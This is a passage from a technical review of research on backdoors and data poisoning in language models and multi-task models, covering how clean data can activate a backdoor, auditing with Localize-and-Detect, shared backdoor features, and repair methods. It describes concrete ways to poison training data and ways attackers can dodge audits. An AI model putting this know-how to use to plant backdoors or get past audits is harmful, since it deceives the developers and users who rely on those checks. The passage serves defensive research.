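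The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes used fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. GPT-4o trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The clean data in these experiments made the misbehaviour narrower. It is less obvious that clean data could create misbehaviour that the poison alone doesn't cause.

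### Clean examples that switch on a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated this. Its first experiment used subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from its teacher through text with no visible connection to the trait. The teacher and student must start from the same model, here Qwen3-8B.

Clarke and colleagues told the teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 lists, none of which contained a word of German. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users or for nobody in particular. A student trained on the combined lists answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

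Longer training doesn't explain this. Students that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still didn't use German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers reached at most 4.0%. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers were most common (58.7%) when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and absent when all or none were.

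The effect isn't limited to subliminal learning:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured with the trigger | Poison alone, % | With clean examples, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Bird names that went out of use after 1838 | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Answers that cheat on a stated test | Misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |
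| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other digits with the patch classified as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The third row concerns emergent misalignment. Its trigger was an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it otherwise. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. The student in the right-hand column saw only 194 bad examples, a fifth as many as the student that trained on poison alone, because every training set had 970 examples. Its rate under the ordinary instruction was 4.5%, about the same as the untrained model's. Clarke and colleagues reported each run's highest rate during training, which inflates the figures somewhat, but they did so for both columns.

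The last row comes from a small image classifier and is the closest to poisoning between tasks. The attacker did not alter any pictures of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, and without clean data the backdoor barely affected them. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch spread the backdoor to most pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding the same number of clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the backdoor's success rate on those digits to 6.2%.

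The clean data has to resemble the poison. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matching tasks with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no more than the poison alone. The trigger is also essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number prompts, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

### Why contrast teaches the trigger

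Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let $u$ be how strongly the student connects the trait with the task, and $v$ how strongly it connects the trait with the trigger. The $n_p$ poisoned examples contain both features and show the trait, so they call for $u+v=1$. The $n_c$ clean examples contain only the task and call for $u=0$. A penalty keeps the student close to the original model, with strength $a$ for the task and $c$ for the trigger. If the clean task matches the poisoned one exactly, training minimizes

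$$n_p\,(1-u-v)^2+(n_c+a)\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the share of the trait that it brings out is $v$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

The task fills the whole prompt and the trigger is only a name, so a smaller coefficient on the task has the same effect on the output as a larger one on the trigger. The penalty therefore favours attributing the output to the task, which means $a$ is much smaller than $c$. Clarke and colleagues use $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ as an illustration.

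With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $u$ is 0.96 and $v$ is 0.03. The student has learned the trait in a sense, but only for lists of numbers, which look the same in German and English. With 100,000 clean examples, $u$ drops to 0.01 because continuing a list no longer predicts the trait, and $v$ rises to 0.76 because only the name still does. If the clean data match the poison less well, only a fraction of $n_c$ counts, and if they are unrelated, none of it does.

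Clean tasks without the trigger made no difference in the previous section's formula for instruction tuning, because that formula described a model that already connected the misbehaviour with the trigger. Here the clean examples create that connection. The correction data that confined the film-review backdoor weakened the connection because they paired the trigger with normal behaviour. In this model, such examples would add to $c$ and lower $v$. Benign tasks also confine a poisoned behaviour when the task itself is the cue, as in PoisonForge, but they can help it spread if the poisoned examples share some other distinctive feature.

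The regression matches the general pattern of the results but not all of them. With these constants, it predicts that poison alone can transmit at most about 3% of the trait, yet in one run Gemma-3-4b answered in German 74.0% of the time after training only on 100,000 poisoned lists. The regression also doesn't account for the training algorithm. Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

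Clarke and colleagues constructed the poisoned datasets, and the language models in these experiments had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also found a different result with risky financial advice, which by itself made a model misaligned on every prompt. Adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Clean data seems to strengthen a backdoor mainly when the poisoned data is too weak to work alone.

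### Judging examples one at a time

A reviewer who read the 5,000 number lists would find nothing wrong with any of them. A more careful developer might fine-tune a test model on the suspicious lists alone, and the test model would answer in English. The data would pass both checks but still produce a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set. Clarke and colleagues conclude that developers can't always tell whether a subset of the data is harmless by examining it alone.

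Examples that look harmless individually can also change a model's behaviour in combination. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset by Betley and others in which 90 questions about personal tastes and facts have answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. No single answer identifies him. The 90 examples share an unusual answer format and are mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When the prompt asked for that format, GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture said its name was Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the usual evaluation questions were misaligned. It behaved normally without the format.

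Commercial training shows signs of the same difficulty. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering Gemini's fine-tuning data for unwanted traits often works surprisingly poorly. For two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts for which having another model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts didn't. The remaining data must still have been able to teach the trait, so a filter that scored each example separately would have deleted the prompts without removing the trait.

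## Auditing and repairing a model that may be poisoned

A developer who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data and has to test the model itself. This is harder when the model performs hundreds of tasks instead of one, because any of them could be poisoned and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Repair is harder too, because the parameters that produce the poisoned behavior may also be used for the clean tasks.

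### How Localize-and-Detect works

Sun and colleagues designed Localize-and-Detect for poison of the PoisonForge kind, which makes a language model insert planted content whenever it performs one particular task. The auditor doesn't know the task or the content, but has the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and a list of 141 candidate tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

The first stage looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most. For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Both models then read the same prompt and continuation, and at every position the auditor records the probabilities that each model gives to the possible next tokens. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

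$$D_{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the base model is certain that the next word is "the", while the fine-tuned model gives "the" and "Guatemala" 50% each. The average $m$ is then 75% and 25%, and the divergence is about 0.22, out of a maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms. The plain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model would divide by zero here.

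A task's score is the average divergence over its prompts and positions:

$$S_A(r)=\frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{x\in P_r}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x}D_{JS}^{(t)}(x)$$

Here $P_r$ is the set of prompts for task $r$, and $T_x$ is the number of positions scored for prompt $x$. The three highest-scoring tasks go on to the second stage.

In that stage the auditor samples three answers to each prompt from both models, which gives up to 90 answers per model on a task. The method then searches the fine-tuned model's answers for strings of one to six words that never occur in the base model's answers. To count in an answer, a string must contain a word that appears in neither that answer's prompt nor any of the base model's answers. The score is the share of answers that contain the most common such string:

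$$S_B(r)=\max_{c}\ \frac{\text{number of answers in which } c \text{ counts}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

The method flags a task if its score is at least 0.60, or 54 answers out of 90, and classifies the model as clean if no task reaches that score. In one poisoned model, for example, "guatemala" appeared in 87% of the short verses.

Both the shortlist and the base model were necessary. When Sun and colleagues skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 106 of 108 poisoned models, but also 21 of 30 clean ones, and they named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned models. When they tested only given tasks but dropped the comparison with the base model's answers, the second stage raised a false alarm in 96 of 430 tests on clean models, versus none with the comparison.

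### Results on 216 poisoned models

Sun and colleagues audited the 108 poisoned copies of Llama-3.1-8B they had used to measure spread, along with 108 copies of Qwen2.5-7B poisoned in the same way. The clean training examples came from 20 tasks.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task ranked first | 12 of 108 | 71 of 108 |
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
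| Content detected when the auditor is told the task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
| Full audit names the right task | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
| Full audit names a wrong task | 1 of 108 | 20 of 108 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

Overall, the audit identified the poisoned task in 54% of the poisoned models. It did much better on strong attacks. It found 45 of the 53 Llama models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the poisoned task, but only 11 of the 55 Llama models with weaker attacks. This is partly because the audit's own threshold is also 60%. A model that advertises a product in 40% of its answers would still be a serious problem, and the audit would usually miss it.

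The threshold could probably be lower. The highest score in the 430 tests on clean models was 0.489. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raised the number of correct reports on Llama from 56 to 65 and still flagged only one of the 30 clean models.

In 19 of the 20 wrong reports on Qwen, the audit named the same dialogue-summarization task, which was part of the clean training data and also caused the false alarm on the clean Qwen model. The verdict "poisoned" was correct, but an auditor who followed it up would have investigated the wrong task.

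False alarms on clean models were rare. The audit flagged only one of the 30, the same one in each of three rounds of sampling, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in its dialogue summaries. In another set of 48 clean models, the audit flagged one or two per round. One of those had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer on a task from its own training data. An auditor can't tell harmless patterns like these from planted content without knowing what the developer trained the model on.

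The audit also detected some attacks through words the attacker never meant to plant. When the planted content was a category, such as the countries of Central America, no single country had to appear often. One model poisoned this way scored 0.74 because of the word "shiny", which occurred in 3 of its 10 poisoned training examples and in none of the clean ones. Of the 17 category attacks the second stage detected on Llama, 12 reached the threshold only through such words. The audit might well have missed these attacks if the poisoned examples had been written in a less repetitive style.

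### More training tasks make the poisoned one harder to find

When the poisoned task didn't rank first on Llama, one of two question-writing tasks always did. Both also ranked in the top three for all eight clean Llama models. One of them was among the 20 clean training tasks, but the other wasn't in the training data, so ordinary fine-tuning on other tasks had changed the model's behaviour on it. An auditor who looks for unusual changes therefore has to account for harmless spread between tasks as well as harmful spread.

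Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned Llama models on clean data from more tasks:

| Clean training tasks | Right task named, shortlist of 3 | Right task named, shortlist of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| 40 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 100 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Most attacks still succeeded with 100 tasks, but the clean tasks had pushed the poisoned one down the ranking. A longer shortlist solved this but required 3.3 times as much sampling of answers. With only 20 tasks, the longer shortlist produced five wrong reports and a false alarm on one of three clean models. Auditors don't know how many tasks the developer used, so they can't choose a safe length in advance. A single-task model wouldn't have this problem, but a weak attack would be hard to detect in any model.

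When the clean data was 1,000 general chat examples instead, the audit identified the right task for 8 of the 12 models with the short list.

How well an audit works also depends on which task was poisoned. Sun and colleagues audited 16 older PoisonForge models, each poisoned with only ten examples, on either summarization or explaining health claims. Six of the attacks had succeeded, but the audit named the right task for only one model and a wrong task for six. The three tasks in the main experiment may therefore have been unusually easy to audit.

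### When the list or the wording is wrong

The audit assumes that the poisoned task is on the candidate list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. For the other eight, it reported the wrong task but the right content, such as "guatemala" or "1997", because the poison had spread to a task still on the list. Spread between tasks can therefore help an auditor, though it did so in only 7% of these models.

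Paraphrasing the instructions for the poisoned task also reduced the number of correct reports, from 55 to 34. Much of this drop came from the poison itself working less often with unfamiliar wording. An audit that uses wording unlike the training data may therefore miss poison that the original wording would activate.

Sun and colleagues tested attackers who know roughly how the audit works and vary the wording of the planted content. In a test with 12 models, varying the wording weakened the attack every time. Only two attacks still succeeded in at least 60% of answers, and the audit caught both. In an earlier test with three models, two attacks stayed above 60%, and the audit missed one of them. These tests were small, and nobody tuned the attacks against the final version of the audit, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. An attacker can also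 choose content that the base model already produces. When the target was "Birds" in short verse, the audit's second stage missed two of three successful attacks.

An existing backdoor scanner, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from text that the model produces, identified the trigger in two of four models that had one but flagged none of 18 models with poisoned tasks. The text from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, but there was no trigger phrase to find because the task itself activates the behaviour.

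Access to the model's internal features didn't help either. Ranking tasks by how much the final layer's features had changed put the poisoned task in the top three for 25 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 when ranking by next-token probabilities. Comparing the features with those of clean fine-tuned models raised the figure to all 108, but the best of these signals detected training on the task rather than poison. In a test on three tasks, it ranked a task first whether its training examples were poisoned or clean.

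### Features that different backdoors have in common

If different backdoors rely on the same internal features, a developer could look for those features without knowing the trigger or the task. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in six language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate model for each backdoor. The backdoored behaviours included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, printing a threatening slogan, giving unsafe advice to users in a certain country, and misjudging the sentiment of a text.

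They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of both into features. For each feature $i$ they computed the average change

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{backdoored}-z_i^{clean}\big]$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten largest changes for at least two of three backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed or amplified these five in models with other backdoors.

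Suppressing one feature lowered the sentiment backdoor's success rate by 96 percentage points, and suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely. Amplifying a third made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts that had no trigger. These results are good evidence that the features can control several backdoors, but weaker evidence that the backdoors share one mechanism. The feature that stopped the refusal backdoor had no effect on the triggered sentiment backdoor, and four of the five features lowered its success rate by at most 4 points. A comparison with randomly chosen features would have made the evidence stronger, since strong steering of almost any kind can disrupt a model.

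Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize triggered prompts for one backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the others. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averages for the six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include the backdoor used for training and use the better of two classifier types for each model. Results for single backdoors varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same type of classifier scored 0.98 on one backdoor and 0.29 on another.

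A detector that scores about 0.8 isn't accurate enough to monitor a product. It might catch 70% of triggered prompts while flagging 25% of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, it would raise about 3,600 false alarms for every correct one. The detector also classifies prompts rather than models, so an auditor without a triggered prompt could run it on a poisoned model and see nothing unusual.

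### Blocking the shared features during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features to prevent backdoors. Their method removes the shared directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training can't easily build a backdoor on them. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or find the poisoned examples.

| Attack success in Qwen3-8B, % | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shared features blocked |
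|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 95.0 | 3.0 |
| Printing a slogan | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 89.0 | 2.0 |
| Misjudging sentiment | 100.0 | 8.6 |

These are large reductions, but the method didn't work everywhere. Refusal backdoors were harder to block, perhaps because a model needs some of the same features to refuse harmful requests. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. The method also has to run during fine-tuning, so it can't repair a model that is already poisoned.

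The method's effect on clean performance is uncertain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.0% with the method and 63.3% without it. The two Gemma models scored about 2 points higher with it, mostly because ordinary fine-tuning on the slogan backdoor had damaged them. The Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored about 25% either way, the same as guessing, so a further loss would have been hard to detect. The MMLU results don't include Qwen3-8B, the model in the table above. They also don't show whether the model still learned the clean tasks in its fine-tuning data, which is what a developer with a multi-task model would most need to know.

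The shared features probably wouldn't help against PoisonForge-style poison. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a model favour Israel when the prompt contained a date in 2027. The five shared features had no reliable effect on it. Two other features did, but they were specific to Hebrew and Israel. The researchers suggest that the shared features switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, while this backdoor only attaches a topic to a cue. Poison that makes a model mention Guatemala in every poem seems closer to this backdoor. Sun and colleagues similarly found that internal features barely distinguished answers with planted content from answers without it (AUROC 0.519).

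### Further training on clean data

The most detailed multi-task evidence on repair comes from Abad and colleagues, whose vision model infers its task from an example picture. Backdoors they planted in one task sometimes affected others. The one in semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a type of object, also nearly quadrupled the error in depth estimation. It ruined single-object segmentation too, a task the model had never trained on.

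They then fine-tuned the model for five epochs on all the clean segmentation data. The table shows how much worse the model performed than an unpoisoned one, before and after this repair. The depth figures are increases in error, and those for the last two tasks are losses in signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality.

| Performance lost, % | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | No trigger, before | No trigger, after |
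|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | 90 | 73 | 2 | 0 |
| Single-object segmentation | 97 | 89 | 16 | 10 |
| Depth | 293 | 57 | 14 | 11 |
| Brightening dark photos | 33 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Removing noise | 42 | 27 | 8 | 2 |

The repair slightly improved clean performance on all of these tasks, but it removed the backdoor very unevenly. An auditor who tested only depth would have seen a dramatic improvement, even though the trigger still ruined both kinds of segmentation. A developer therefore has to test a repair on every task, not only the one where somebody first noticed the problem.

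A developer who doesn't know which task the attacker poisoned may also choose the wrong data for the repair. In another model, the backdoor was in the task of removing rain from photos, and the trigger lowered the structural similarity between the output and the correct picture by about 52%. Fine-tuning on the full rain data cut the drop to 16%, but fine-tuning on segmentation data cut it only to 44%, and on dark photos only to 49%. Fine-tuning on dark photos also made the model slightly worse at removing rain when no trigger was present.

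Abad and colleagues' figures for dark photos don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning removed the backdoor from simpler tasks. When the backdoor was in the dark-photo task and they fine-tuned on all of that task's clean data, the trigger still reduced image quality by 39%, compared with 42% before. The dataset contains only 485 photos, so five epochs may have been too little training to change much. Small tasks, which benefit most from sharing, may therefore also be the hardest to repair with their own data.

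Any poisoned model is hard to audit or repair, partly because clean data don't contain the trigger. The uneven results across tasks and the risk of choosing the wrong data arise only because the tasks share a model. Abad and colleagues recommend fine-tuning any untrusted model on the largest possible combination of datasets. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the savings from downloading a trained model.

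### Removing suspicious parameters or data

Pruning is meant to remove the parameters that carry a backdoor. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* applies a version of this to merged models. It computes a small change to the input that alters the merged model's answers, as a guess at what a trigger might look like. It then finds the parameters most sensitive to that change and resets them to their pretrained values, along with parameters on which the contributors' tasks conflict.

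In one test, the researchers merged two backdoored models for satellite images with four clean models for digits, house numbers, cars and textures. With the best existing merging method, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on the satellite tasks and more than 35% on average over all six, so the average on the four clean tasks was probably around 17%. Some of that may be ordinary error, since a wrong answer on the digit task, for example, will sometimes match the attacker's target by chance.

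Resetting the suspicious parameters lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points across settings and accuracy by about 1%. Where attacks had succeeded 70% of the time, most would still work. The method can't be much more aggressive, because some of the parameters it resets also hold useful knowledge about the clean tasks.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* sees the same difficulty in any direct editing of parameters, and proposes training a repair instead. The developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on ordinary examples and on disturbed copies with correct labels. This gives a change in weights $\Delta\theta_{anti}$, which the developer mixes with the merged model's change $\Delta\theta_m$:

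$$\theta'=\theta_{pre}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta\theta_m+\alpha\,\Delta\theta_{anti}$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, the backdoor's contribution shrinks to 70% of its original size, but so do the clean tasks' contributions. The repair therefore has to restore what the clean tasks lose, and it is trained to preserve the features of ordinary images. The method predicts the effect on features by assuming that mixing two models' weights mixes their features in the same proportions. The paper proves that the error in this assumption is at most proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and to the squared distance between the two models' weights. The effect is thus more predictable with a small $\alpha$ than with an equal mix, but a small $\alpha$ also leaves more of the backdoor in place. The paper reports strong protection with both full fine-tuning and adapters.

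Developers can filter the training data only if they still have it. Activation clustering failed in the speech experiments of *Where Do Backdoors Live?* because the shared encoder's features for other tasks obscured the trigger.

### Evidence from released models

All of these audits and repairs were laboratory experiments on models that researchers had poisoned or already knew to be poisoned. They don't show how many publicly released models are poisoned, or how often the poison spreads to other tasks.

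The experiments give some idea of how a survey of released models would turn out. Suppose an auditor ran Localize-and-Detect on 1,000 models, ten of them poisoned. If it found about half of the poisoned models and flagged one clean model in 30, as in the experiments, it would flag about 38 models, of which only five would be poisoned. Each audit would take only about 0.2 hours on a modern graphics processor once the base model's outputs were stored. Most of the work would be checking the flagged models by hand.

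Access could be a bigger obstacle, because the audit needs the base model and the probabilities that both models give to text the auditor supplies. Probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each position are enough, but some commercial interfaces don't return probabilities for supplied text. Anyone who releases a fine-tuned model could make an audit much easier by also releasing the base model and a list of the tasks in the training data.
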